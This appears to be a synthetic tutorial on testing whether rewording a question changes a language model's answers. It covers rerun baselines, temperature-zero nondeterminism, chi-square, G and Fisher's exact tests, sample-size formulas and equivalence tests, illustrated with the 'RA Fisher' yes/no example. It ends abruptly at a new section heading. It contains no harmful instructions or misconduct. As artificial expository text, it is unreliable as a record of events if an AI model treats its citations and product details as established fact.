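# Testing whether rewording a question changes a language model's answer: statistical tests and sample sizes

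## Why one changed answer proves little

A large language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs it picks one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get different answers. This makes it harder to measure prompt sensitivity, which is whether the phrasing of a question changes the answer. Asking a question once in each of two wordings cannot reliably show prompt sensitivity, because the answers might have differed even if the wording had stayed the same. Statistical tests account for this randomness.

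A *wording* is one phrasing of a question, and a *paraphrase* is another wording meant to keep the meaning. Under fixed settings, the model gives each possible answer to a wording with some probability, and these probabilities form the wording's *answer distribution*. A *draw* is one answer sampled from that distribution. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, define the same distribution for texts of any kind and point out that the obvious check compares only one draw with another, so any difference between them may be chance.

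Survey researchers faced this problem first, with human respondents. In a split-sample experiment, they randomly divide a sample in half, give each half a different wording of a question, and compare the answers. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (Helm and Priebe, 2026) traces such designs to Sudman and Bradburn in 1974 and Schuman and Presser in 1981. Models are easier to test than people in one respect, because a researcher can ask a model the identical question a thousand times without it keeping any memory of the earlier times.

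### How often a model contradicts itself

Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time. If it is asked the question twice in identical words, the probability of "yes" then "no" is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the probability of "no" then "yes" is the same. The two answers therefore differ in 32% of pairs.

Suppose rewording the question has no effect, so the model still answers "yes" 80% of the time. If we draw one answer for each wording, the two will differ in 32% of cases, just as two answers to the same wording would. A researcher who tried a hundred questions like this one, with one draw per wording, would count about 32 changed answers and might report a flip rate of 32%, even though the wording has no influence on the model. These differences are *sampling noise*, which arises only because each answer is a random draw.

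If a model answers "yes" to a yes/no question with probability p, two independent answers to the same wording differ with probability 2p(1 − p). This probability is highest, at 50%, when the model is evenly split. It is 9.5% when p is 0.95, and zero only when the model always gives the same answer.

If rewording has a large effect, cutting the "yes" rate from 80% to 60%, single answers drawn from the two wordings will differ in 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 44% of cases. With no effect, and a "yes" rate of 80% for both wordings, they would differ in 32% of cases. A changed answer is therefore only about 1.4 times as likely under the 20-point effect, which makes it very weak evidence that rewording matters. An unchanged answer is also weak evidence that it doesn't, because it occurs 56% of the time despite the effect.

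Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, supply a real pair, which will serve as the running example. They put two questions to LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta: "RA Fisher was a statistician. Was he great?" and the same with full stops in the initials, "R.A. Fisher". With 168,700 draws per wording, enough to fix each rate to within about 0.2 percentage points, the model answered "yes" 87.0% of the time without the stops and 94.8% with them. (The figure caption that reports these rates words the second question "Was he a great man?", so the stops may not account for the whole gap.)

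| "Yes" rates under wordings A and B | Two draws of A differ | Two draws of B differ | One draw of each differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 80% | 32.0% | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| 80% and 60% | 32.0% | 48.0% | 44.0% |
| 87.0% and 94.8% (the Fisher pair) | 22.6% | 9.9% | 16.8% |

In the bottom row, answers to the undotted question disagree with each other more often than they disagree with answers to the dotted one. The model is less decided about the undotted question, and that indecision produces more contradictions than the change of wording does. For yes/no answers, the disagreement rate between two wordings equals the average of their two self-disagreement rates plus the square of the gap in "yes" rates. A 20-point gap adds 4 percentage points, and the 7.8-point gap in the Fisher pair adds 0.6.

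This kind of self-disagreement is the *rerun baseline*, meaning how much a model's answers differ when it is asked the identical question again. Any figure for the effect of rewording needs to be reported with this baseline. Measuring it can take many runs. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026), a study of product recommendations from models with web search, used 6,000 runs for the baseline alone. It repeated each of 50 prompts word for word 30 times within a single day, in four combinations of model and reasoning effort.

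Most of the apparent effect of rewording a question can be variation that occurs even when the wording stays the same. In an experiment from *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), 42 models answered 30 queries and their paraphrases, 20 times per wording. An embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, scored how similar the answers were, with identical answers scoring 1. The average similarity was 0.821 between answers to the same wording and 0.781 between answers to the original wording and answers to its paraphrases. Most of the difference between 0.781 and 1 is therefore present without any rewording.

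### What a statistical test does

A test begins with a *null hypothesis*, the possibility it is meant to rule out. For the Fisher pair, the null hypothesis is that the model has the same "yes" rate under both wordings.

A researcher who does not know the true rates might take ten draws of each wording and get nine "yes" answers to the dotted question and six to the undotted one. If the null hypothesis is true, the labels "dotted" and "undotted" are arbitrary, so the researcher can shuffle them among the twenty answers, fifteen of which are "yes". A split at least as uneven as nine to six, in either direction, turns up in 30% of shuffles. This is the *p-value*, the probability of getting data at least as far from the null hypothesis as the data in hand, assuming that hypothesis is true. (This calculation is called Fisher's exact test, and Acharyya and colleagues used it on their pair.) People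 often misread the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

The Fisher in the question is the same Fisher the test is named after. *On the Logic (plus some history and philosophy) of Statistical Tests* (2018) explains his reasoning, which needs only one hypothesis. If the p-value is tiny, either something very rare has happened or the hypothesis is wrong. The paper also mentions a much older example from 1710, when Arbuthnot used London birth records to test the hypothesis that boys and girls are equally likely.

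Researchers later turned this into a decision rule with two error rates. The researcher picks a threshold in advance, usually 5%, and rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below it. The *false-positive rate* is how often the procedure reports a difference when there is none, and a valid procedure keeps it at or below the threshold. With fifteen "yes" answers in twenty, the p-value falls below 5% only if they split ten to five between the two wordings, which gives a p-value of 3%.

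*Power* is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. With true rates of 87.0% and 94.8%, the ten-draw experiment would reject the null hypothesis only about three times in a thousand repetitions. A p-value of 30% from such an experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the full stops matter, and it would be a mistake to conclude from it that "wording had no effect".

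The *effect size* is the magnitude of the difference, here 7.8 percentage points. More draws make its estimate more precise but don't change its true value. The p-value, however, tends to shrink with more draws whenever the true difference isn't zero. Acharyya and colleagues demonstrate both points, using the undotted question compared with itself as a control. As the number of draws grew, the p-values for the reworded question diverged from the control's, and at 168,700 draws per wording the reworded question's p-value was practically zero. Without an effect size, a reader can't tell whether a small p-value reflects a large change or a large number of draws.

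### Three questions that pass for one

Someone who asks whether wording matters may have any of these in mind:

- Do these two wordings have different answer distributions?
- Is the difference large enough to matter?
- Does wording matter in general for this kind of question?

A standard test checks whether the two output distributions differ. Rauba and colleagues, for instance, use equality of the two distributions as their null hypothesis. The distributions for the Fisher pair plainly differ, but so will those for a great many pairs, because, as Acharyya and colleagues observe, a small change to a query typically changes the response distribution. Given enough draws, a test of exact equality will therefore reject for almost any edit, and its result will depend mostly on how many draws the researcher takes.

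Whether a 7.8-point difference matters depends on how the answers are used. A person who asks once about Fisher will hardly notice, since the two wordings give the same answer 83% of the time. A firm that let the model approve or refuse applications would notice 78 extra approvals per thousand. Acharyya and colleagues call results like theirs statistically but not operationally significant. A p-value can't show whether a difference matters, so the researcher has to choose beforehand the largest difference worth ignoring, called the *equivalence margin*.

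A claim about wording in general needs a different kind of evidence, because two wordings are a sample of two no matter how many draws each one gets. The 337,400 draws in the Fisher experiment give precise estimates of two rates, but they don't show what a third paraphrase would do, let alone what would happen with a question about another statistician. To support the general claim, a researcher must vary both the wordings and the questions, and must treat draws that share a wording as one cluster of related observations. I think most confusion in this area comes from treating a precise result about one pair of wordings as a finding about "prompt sensitivity".

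The right comparison depends on the question. *Compared to What?* (2026) argues that the effect of a targeted edit, such as changing one detail of a patient's record, means little until it is compared with a reference distribution. Rerunning the unchanged prompt measures the model's randomness, and the effect of a targeted edit should probably exceed that. The paper's main comparison, though, is a *paraphrase baseline*, which is how much answers change under rewordings that should not matter. An edit can change answers much more than rerunning does and still change them no more than any other rewording would.

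### When the distribution can be read off, and when it cannot

Sampling is unnecessary when the model answers in a single token and the interface shows the probabilities of the possible tokens. The researcher can add up the probabilities of the tokens that count as "yes" under each wording and compare the two totals directly, without a p-value.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates how much next-token probabilities reduce the variance of an average score over many questions. He splits the score on each question into the model's true success rate on that question and a random part that comes from the draw. Next-token probabilities give the true success rate directly, which removes the random part. In his example, where true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this cuts the variance of the average by two thirds compared with grading one draw per question.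 Grading two draws per question cuts it by a third, four by a half, and six by five ninths. The last third of the one-draw variance comes from the choice of questions, and only more questions will reduce it.

Single-token answers are a special case. A model that writes out a chain of thought first can reach "yes" through a huge number of different chains, and the probability of "yes" is the sum over all of them. Free-text answers have the same problem. Rauba and colleagues note that the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with length; with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 ten-token texts. Many of those would mean the same thing. "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" are different strings with different probabilities, but they give the same advice. In these cases the researcher must estimate the distribution from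 a finite sample of answers.

Testers who can't see the probabilities of a model's answers must repeat each query, even when the answers are short. Helm and Priebe, who assume that users can reach a model only through its provider's interface, ask for plain "Yes" or "No" answers and still have to repeat each query because they cannot observe the distribution. In *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, OpenAI tells them to remove the settings that return token probabilities from any request in which the model reasons before answering. Reasoning cannot be switched off in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. It can be in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, so token probabilities may still be available for answers those models give without reasoning.

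### Why temperature zero is no way out

Temperature controls how randomly a language model's tokens are chosen. At 1, the software samples from the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower values favour the more likely tokens more strongly, and at 0 the software always picks the most likely one. Setting temperature to 0 seems to remove sampling noise, since each wording should then have one answer and any change should come from the wording.

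Comparing answers at temperature 0 hides how much a rewording changes the probability of each answer. For example, a model might answer a question with one token, "yes" or "no". A rewording that cuts the probability of "yes" from 95% to 55% doesn't change the answer at temperature 0, because "yes" is still more likely. A rewording that cuts it from 51% to 49% changes the answer to "no".

For related reasons, Miller advises against changing the sampling temperature. If true success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, temperature 0 rounds each to 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. If they are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, the rounding also raises the average score from 2/3 to 3/4, so the model looks better than it is at its normal setting. He makes an exception for studies of how the model behaves at the new temperature.

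Setting the temperature to 0 does not entirely remove the noise. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0 on Qwen3-235B, a large open model. The runs produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

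The cause is that computers round as they add, so the order of additions can slightly change a sum. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of a batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects that order. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the texts differ from that point on. When Thinking Machines rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 runs were identical, though in a separate speed test the improved version took 42 seconds for a job that had taken 26. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors also affect outputs, and that reasoning models are affected most, because an early rounding difference can change the whole chain of thought that follows.

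A rerun baseline is therefore necessary even at temperature 0. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), the share of distinct outputs from OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini was 0.57 when the inputs varied and 0.24 when they were identical. For Meta's llama3.1-8b, the shares were 0.27 and 0.09. Varying the inputs increased variety in both models, but the right baseline for gpt-4o-mini's 0.57 is 0.24, not the zero that a study assuming determinism would have used.

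Short verdicts vary less than long texts. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) checked how often one answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the verdict from five answers on whether the model refuses a request. Agreement was 98.7% at temperature 0, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1, though some of it is automatic because the single answer is one of the five. Verdicts at temperature 0 are therefore repeatable for this kind of task, but they don't show what users see at higher temperatures, where the model may sometimes refuse and sometimes comply with the same request.

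Many current models no longer let developers set the temperature to 0. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, ran its grammar task once at temperature 0 and three times at each model's default, and reports that some reasoning models do not accept 0. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide* for its Claude Opus models, any non-default temperature has returned an error since Opus 4.7, and a temperature of 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to omit the setting. According to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page, the interface ignores a custom temperature. A script written for an older model, with temperature 0 in every request, will therefore run on that model without an error but return ordinary random draws.

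## A yes/no question in two wordings: chi-square, G and exact tests, and sample sizes

The simplest experiment on wording has one question, two wordings and two possible answers, as in the Fisher pair. Acharyya and colleagues asked the model the undotted and dotted questions r times each and compared the answers with Fisher's exact test. They ran this experiment 100 times at each value of r. As a control, they ran it with two separate batches of answers to the undotted question, where any difference had to be sampling noise.

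They repeated the experiment because the p-value varies from run to run. In the control, no more than about 5 p-values in 100 should fall below 5%, whatever r is. With the reworded question, the share below 5% estimates the test's power. At the measured "yes" rates of 87.0% and 94.8%, Fisher's exact test should reject the null hypothesis in roughly four experiments out of ten with 100 draws per wording, and in practically all of them with 1,000.

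The control's p-values may be unevenly spread between 0 and 1 even if the script is correct, although textbooks often suggest that p-values are spread evenly when the null hypothesis is true. Bland (2013), in *Do Baseline P-Values Follow a Uniform Distribution in Randomised Trials?*, simulated 10,000 comparisons of two groups of ten yes/no observations drawn from the same distribution. Only a few distinct p-values occurred, because so few different tables are possible. With 1,000 observations per group, the histogram still had peaks and troughs, but 5.6% of the p-values fell below 0.05, close to the intended 5%.

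These rates come from unusual settings. In the same paper's larger experiment, the team set the temperature to 1.9, which makes unlikely answers much more common, and told the model to respond only with "yes" or "no". They collected more than 20 million answers in about 100 hours on one graphics processor, for roughly $200. One-word answers from a small model are cheap, so cost is seldom a good reason to collect only a few.

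### One table, three tests

Suppose a researcher takes 100 draws of each wording and the counts come out close to the measured rates.

| | "Yes" | "No" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "RA Fisher" | 87 | 13 | 100 |
| "R.A. Fisher" | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Total | 182 | 18 | 200 |

The chi-square test compares these counts with the counts expected if the wording made no difference. The two wordings together gave 182 "yes" answers in 200 draws, or 91%, so the expected counts are 91 "yes" and 9 "no" for each wording. Every observed count differs from its expected count by 4. For each cell, the test squares this difference and divides by the expected count. The test statistic is the sum of the results, 16/91 + 16/91 + 16/9 + 16/9 = 3.91. The two "no" cells account for about nine tenths of the total because their squared differences are divided by 9 instead of 91.

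When wording has no effect and the counts are large, this sum approximately follows the chi-square distribution. The distribution's shape depends on the *degrees of freedom*, the number of cells that can vary independently once the row and column totals are fixed. A 2 × 2 table has one degree of freedom because, given the totals, the count of 13 determines the other three. With one degree of freedom and no wording effect, the sum exceeds 3.84 in 5% of experiments. The observed sum of 3.91 is slightly higher, and its p-value is 0.048.

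The G test uses the same expected counts and the same curve but measures the gaps with logarithms. For each cell it multiplies the observed count by the natural logarithm of observed over expected, adds up the four results and doubles the sum. Here G is 4.03 and the p-value 0.045. The chi-square sum is in fact an approximation to G, as Berrett and Samworth (2021), in *USP*, explain. (Divided by twice the total number of draws, G is also the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two observed answer distributions, a measure that returns with the brand recommendations.)

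Fisher's exact test, the label shuffle described earlier, treats the totals as fixed, here 18 "no" answers in 200 draws, and computes the probability of each split directly, without a curve. The probability of a table is the product of the factorials of the four row and column totals, divided by the factorial of the grand total and by the factorials of the four counts. For a split of 13 to 5 in favour of one named wording, this gives 2.9%. The two-sided p-value adds up the probabilities of all tables that are no more likely than the observed one, a rule also used by *PyHLA*, a program for linking gene variants to diseases. Here those tables are the splits of 13 to 5 or more uneven in either direction, and their probabilities add up to 8.1%.

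The same 200 answers therefore give p-values of 0.048, 0.045 and 0.081. At the 5% threshold, a researcher would report an effect of wording after either of the first two tests but not after the third. *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables* (Choi, Blume and Dupont, 2015) gives an example with a wider gap, with 1 success in 10 under one treatment and 5 in 10 under another. The p-value is 0.049 from a likelihood ratio test, which is related to the G test, 0.051 from the chi-square test, and 0.141 from Fisher's exact test. Yates' continuity correction, an adjustment that brings the chi-square test closer to Fisher's, gives 0.143.

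### Why the exact test is cautious

The disagreement arises mostly because counts are whole numbers, so the p-value moves in steps. With 18 "no" answers in the table, a split of 13 to 5 has an exact p-value of 8.1%, and the next split, 14 to 4, has one of 2.4%. A researcher who rejects below 5% therefore rejects only at 14 to 4 or a more uneven split, which gives a false-positive rate of 2.4%. Statisticians call such a test *conservative* because its false-positive rate is below the chosen limit, and it loses power as a result.

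The *mid-p-value* is a common remedy. It adds half the probability of the observed split and its mirror image to the full probability of all more extreme splits. For the Fisher table it is 0.053. Its false-positive rate can exceed 5%, so the strict guarantee no longer holds.

Choi and colleagues trace the dispute over Fisher's test, now more than seventy years old, partly to the question of which totals the experimenter fixed. Someone comparing two wordings chooses the number of draws for each, but not the total number of "yes" answers. Critics object that the exact test loses information by treating the "yes" total as fixed. Choi and colleagues find that this loss is often practically nil, and attribute the test's conservatism to the discrete steps in its possible p-values. They prefer to report a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another.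 For the Fisher table, the best-fitting pair of separate rates predicts the counts 7.5 times as well as the best-fitting common rate. This ratio slightly overstates the evidence for a difference, because two free rates can always fit at least as well as one.

This matters little with many draws, because the steps become small and the tests converge. With few draws, the researcher should choose the test before seeing the counts, because running all three on a table like this one and reporting the smallest p-value gives a higher false-positive rate than any of the tests alone.

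### When answers are rare

The chi-square and G tests get their p-values from a smooth curve that fits badly when expected counts are small. Berrett and Samworth show that textbook rules of thumb for when the counts are large enough are inconsistent. One rule requires every expected count to be at least 1 and no more than 20% of them to be below 5. Under another, it is enough for all of them to be at least 5. Berrett and Samworth give the example of a table that sorts 300 survey respondents by marital status and education into 20 cells. Four cells have expected counts below 5, so the table passes the first rule and fails the second.

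A large number of draws does not settle the matter, because what counts is how many times the rarer answer turns up. Language models often give one answer nearly always, so this problem is common in prompt experiments. Suppose a model answers "no" 2% of the time under both wordings, and a researcher takes 100 draws of each. The expected "no" count is only 2 per wording. The false-positive rates of the three tests, each with a 5% threshold, can be worked out by listing all possible tables:

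| True rates, the same for both wordings | Draws per wording | Chi-square | G | Fisher's exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% "yes" | 10 | 4.2% | 5.2% | 1.3% |
| 98% "yes" | 100 | 4.0% | 9.5% | 0.5% |

The G test gives false positives almost twice as often as it should. This happens mainly when one wording produces three "no" answers and the other none. G is then 4.2, which is above the significance threshold, but when there are three "no" answers in total, they all fall under one wording by chance a quarter of the time.

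The chi-square test gives more accurate p-values than the G test because its statistic follows the chi-square curve more closely. *The Two-Way Likelihood Ratio (G) Test* (2012) recommends G for small amounts of data on the ground that chi-square is only an approximation to G, which is true but doesn't make G's p-values more accurate. Alenazi (2020), in *A Monte Carlo comparison of categorical tests of independence*, simulated pairs of unrelated variables with two to five possible values each and up to 1,000 observations. In the main set of simulations, the chi-square test held its 5% false-positive rate in all 33 settings and the G test in 7. With evenly spread data, the chi-square test held it in 20 settings and the G test in 12. Alenazi concludes that the rule about expected counts of 5 has little validity for the chi-square test.

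Berrett and Samworth, however, show that even for a 2 × 2 table, at any sample size, there is some true null hypothesis for which the chi-square test's false-positive rate is far from the intended one. This is compatible with the simulation results, because simulations cover a limited set of cases and the proof concerns the worst case. For two wordings with equal numbers of draws, the chi-square test is a reasonable default, but the G-test is not. An exact or simulated p-value is safer when the rarer answer has an expected count below about 5.

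### More answers and more wordings

The same chi-square and G formulas work for larger tables. Each wording gets a row and each possible answer a column. The expected count in a cell is still its row total times its column total, divided by the grand total, and the sum runs over all the cells. The degrees of freedom are (rows − 1) × (columns − 1). Two wordings of a four-option question give three degrees of freedom, which raises the 5% threshold from 3.84 for a two-by-two table to 7.81. Five wordings of a yes/no question give four degrees of freedom and a threshold of 9.49.

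A single test of many wordings checks whether any of them differ, and it can miss a difference that a comparison of two wordings would detect. If the Fisher table had a third wording, with 91 "yes" answers in 100, the expected counts would still be 91 and 9, and the chi-square sum would stay at 3.91 because the new row matches those counts exactly. But the test would now have two degrees of freedom, and the p-value would rise from 0.048 to 0.14. When the test does reject, it doesn't identify which wording is responsible. The researcher then has to compare pairs of wordings and correct for the number of comparisons, a problem that the medical vignettes raise on a larger scale.

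The chi-square test assumes that the answers are independent. Separate requests to a model, with fixed settings and no shared conversation, meet this assumption well enough. Pooling answers from several questions violates it, because answers to the same question resemble each other. Pooling answers from several paraphrases as if they came from one wording also violates it.

### Simulated p-values for sparse tables

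A question with many possible answers often produces a *sparse* table, in which many cells are empty or nearly so. If an answer never appears under any wording, its expected count is zero and the chi-square sum is undefined. Researchers usually delete the empty column, but Berrett and Samworth point out that this changes the hypothesis under test if the model could have given that answer. Fisher's test still applies in principle, but *Goodness of fit statistics for sparse contingency tables* (2010) notes that the computation becomes unmanageable as the table grows, so statisticians simulate instead.

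The procedure shuffles the wording labels as in Fisher's test, but samples the shuffles at random. The researcher computes the chi-square sum for the real table, shuffles the labels among all the answers, computes the sum again, and repeats this perhaps 9,999 times. The p-value is the share of tables, including the real one, whose sum is at least as large as the real one's. Berrett and Samworth stress that such a test keeps its false-positive rate at or below the threshold for every sample size, and they call it a surprisingly rarely applied fix. For a 2 × 2 table with equal rows, shuffling gives the same p-value as Fisher's test, apart from simulation error, and is therefore just as conservative. Chi-square and G rank the possible splits in the same order, so either would give about 0.081 for the Fisher table.

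The p-value has to count the real table along with the shuffled ones, so if b of m shuffles produce a sum at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1). Many programs report b/m, which can be exactly zero. According to *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016), this understates the p-value by about 1/m and often raises the false-positive rate. The smallest p-value that 999 shuffles can give is 0.001. Berrett and Samworth get that value for the marital-status table with their own test, which sums the squared gaps without dividing by the expected counts, so that a near-empty cell can't dominate the sum. The ordinary chi-square test gives 0.0235 for the same table.

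A simulated p-value also contains simulation error. *Sequential Implementation of Monte Carlo Tests with Uniformly Bounded Resampling Risk* gives an example with 39 observations spread over 35 cells. The G test's large-sample approximation gives a p-value of 0.031, while simulating 1,000 tables in which the two variables are unrelated gives 0.041. If the exact value is about 0.04, a simulation of that size has a standard error of 0.006, and roughly one run in twenty would give a p-value above 0.05, making the result non-significant. The paper's algorithm keeps simulating until it can place the p-value above or below the threshold with a small, bounded risk of error. For this table it stopped after 8,574 simulations, with an estimate of 0.040. Simulating a table takes far less compute than generating a model's answer, so there is little reason to stop at 1,000.

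### How many draws to take

A researcher can work out the necessary number of draws before starting. Let the true "yes" rates be p₁ and p₂, let δ be the difference between them, and let each wording get n draws. A single yes/no draw has variance p(1 − p). The observed difference between the two wordings therefore varies around δ with a standard error, its typical chance deviation, of

SE = √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n).

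A test at the 5% level rejects when the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The observed difference is above δ − 0.84 SE in 80% of experiments, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. The power is therefore 80% when these two points coincide, that is, when δ − 0.84 SE = 1.96 SE, or δ = 2.80 SE. Substituting the standard error and solving for n gives

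n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²,

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80, computed before rounding. For the Fisher pair, the two variances are 0.113 and 0.049, and δ² is 0.0061. The result is 210 draws per wording. (A common variant, which computes the variance from the pooled rate, gives 213.) The 100-draw experiment had a power of only about 48% with the chi-square test. Its p-value of 0.048 was a matter of luck, because slightly more than half of such experiments would miss the effect.

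Fisher's exact test needs more draws because of its caution. The usual correction adds about 2/δ draws per wording.

| "Yes" rates | Shift | Draws per wording, chi-square | Draws per wording, Fisher's exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | 20 points | 90 | 100 |
| 50% and 60% | 10 points | 385 | 405 |
| 50% and 55% | 5 points | 1,560 | 1,600 |
| 90% and 95% | 5 points | 430 | 470 |
| 87.0% and 94.8% | 7.8 points | 210 | 235 |
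| 98% and 99% | 1 point | 2,320 | 2,510 |

These figures are rounded and assume a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power. Halving the shift roughly quadruples the number of draws, because the formula divides by δ². Detecting a 5-point shift takes more than three times as many draws around 50% as it does near 95%, where answers vary less.

For a question with more than two options, the sample size can be calculated from the chi-square sum. The part of the sum due to a real difference grows in proportion to the number of draws, and a test with three degrees of freedom has 80% power when that part reaches 10.9, compared with 7.85 for one degree of freedom. Suppose a model chooses among four options with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 under one wording, and 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 under the other. The averages are 0.35, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.15. Only the first and last options differ, each by 0.05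 from its average, so each draw per wording adds 2 × (0.05²/0.35 + 0.05²/0.15) = 0.048 to the expected sum. Dividing 10.9 by 0.048 gives about 230 draws per wording. A researcher who had predicted that the last option would gain could test it against the rest with just under 200 draws per wording.

Miller derives a formula in the same way for a score averaged over many questions, where the choice of questions adds a second source of variance. In his example, detecting a 3-point difference between two models requires 969 questions. With 198 questions, the smallest reliably detectable difference is 13.2 points for one draw per question and 7.5 points for ten.

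At the other extreme, the 168,700 draws per wording in the Fisher experiment give a chi-square sum of about 6,200. Because rejection is almost certain in such cases, Acharyya and colleagues test a new wording against a family of harmless ones, as the next section describes.

### How many draws published studies take

Published experiments on wording often use far fewer draws than these. *AlienBench* (2026), which measures how novel language models' outputs are, compared a baseline prompt with five hand-written paraphrases, using 10 responses per model for each prompt. One model's mean score was 5.16 under the baseline and between 5.27 and 7.97 under the paraphrases. The paper called two wordings consistent if they ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave similar scores. Few pairs met the ranking condition, and the paper acknowledges that sampling noise may be part of the reason.

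Ten draws of each wording give little information about a yes/no question. If a rewording moves the "yes" rate from 50% to 70%, the chi-square test detects the change 13% of the time with that many draws, and Fisher's exact test detects it 5% of the time. With three draws of each wording, the exact test can't produce a significant result, because even three "yes" answers to one wording and three "no" answers to the other give a p-value of 0.10. The chi-square test gives 0.014 for the same six answers, but its approximation is unreliable for samples this small.

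Some studies take a majority vote over a few draws instead. *Compared to What?* uses the majority of three runs with different random seeds for some of its measures, and also runs a separate test on ten sampled answers per prompt. Voting reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. If a model answers "yes" 80% of the time, the majority of three draws is "yes" 89.6% of the time. Two such votes on the identical wording still disagree 19% of the time, compared with 32% for two single draws.

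*The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tests whether emotional stories sway a model's approval decisions, using 20 draws per condition. At the observed approval rate of 35%, the paper reports a smallest detectable shift of about 44 percentage points, though its printed formula gives 42. A nonsignificant change in a single condition therefore doesn't rule out a very large effect. The paper bases its main conclusion on 14,618 pooled answers, which lowers the smallest detectable shift to about 2 points if those answers are independent.

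In *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026), 26 models answered high-school statistics questions 30 times as written and 30 times with added context that should not matter. For every model, the differences in the number of correct answers centred near zero, which is decent evidence against a net shift in accuracy. It is much weaker evidence about any one question, because 30 answers per wording can reliably detect only a shift of about 32 points from a starting rate of 50%. Even two batches of 30 answers to the identical question would typically differ by about four correct answers.

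*One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) used a larger sample, repeating each of its data-science prompts about 100 times, which would be enough to detect a 19-point shift from 50%. It found that most earlier studies had not examined how answers vary over repeated trials. *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (2025) counted 31 code benchmarks from 2023 whose developers repeated their experiments, 79 from 2024 and 111 from 2025, but a significant fraction still ran everything once. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) asks researchers to justify the number of repetitions, for example with a power analysis or by checking that the results stabilize as runs are added.

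Too few draws also exaggerate the effects that get reported. With ten draws per wording, Fisher's exact test rejects only if the sample "yes" rates differ by at least 50 points. If a team tested hundreds of rewordings like the added full stops, each with a true effect of 7.8 points, and published only the significant results, every published effect would be at least six times its true size.

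## Differences too small to matter: equivalence tests and families of wordings

A chi-square test will detect a difference between almost any two wordings if there are enough draws, and will usually miss it if there are few. A developer who has reworded a prompt therefore can't use either result to judge whether the answers will stay roughly the same.

Researchers often treat a non-significant difference as evidence of no difference, or report no test at all. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model, which stores its numbers less precisely to save memory, performs about as well as the original. None of the 16 claims had a preset limit on how large a difference would still count as equal.

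A researcher can fix an equivalence margin beforehand and test whether the true difference between two wordings is smaller than that margin. Alternatively, the researcher can measure how much the "yes" rate varies across a family of harmless rewordings and check whether the rate for a new wording falls outside that range.

### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test swaps the usual hypotheses. The null hypothesis is that the two "yes" rates differ by the margin Δ or more, and the researcher claims equivalence only if the data reject it. With too few draws, the researcher therefore usually can't claim equivalence, whereas an ordinary test would often give a non-significant result that can be mistaken for "no effect".

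The standard procedure is *two one-sided tests*, or TOST. One tests the hypothesis that wording A's rate exceeds wording B's by at least Δ, and the other tests the hypothesis that B's exceeds A's by at least Δ. The wordings are declared equivalent only if both tests reject at the 5% level. The two tests need no correction for multiple comparisons because the true difference can lie beyond only one of the two margins. A false claim of equivalence requires the test for that margin to reject wrongly, which happens at most 5% of the time.

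Each one-sided test at the 5% level rejects when the observed difference is at least 1.645 standard errors inside the margin. Both tests therefore reject exactly when the 90% confidence interval, which is the observed difference plus and minus 1.645 standard errors, fits between −Δ and +Δ. This is why a 5% test goes with a 90% interval. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* describes the interval and the pair of tests as two ways of making the same decision.

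The Fisher pair shows how the two kinds of test are related. The rows below assume that the rate in each sample is as close to the measured rate as whole-number counts allow.

| Draws per wording | "Yes" gap and 90% interval, in points | Significant difference? | Equivalent within ±10? | Equivalent within ±5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.0 (1.4 to 14.6) | Barely | No | No |
| 1,000 | 7.8 (5.7 to 9.9) | Yes | Yes | No |
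| 168,700 | 7.8 (7.6 to 8.0) | Yes | Yes | No |

With 1,000 draws, the wordings differ significantly and are also equivalent within 10 points, because the gap is real but smaller than 10 points. With 100 draws, the equivalence test fails because the interval is too wide. With 168,700 draws, it fails at ±5 points because the gap is larger than 5 points. When the test fails, the interval shows which of these two reasons applies.

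### The same puzzles in English and Korean

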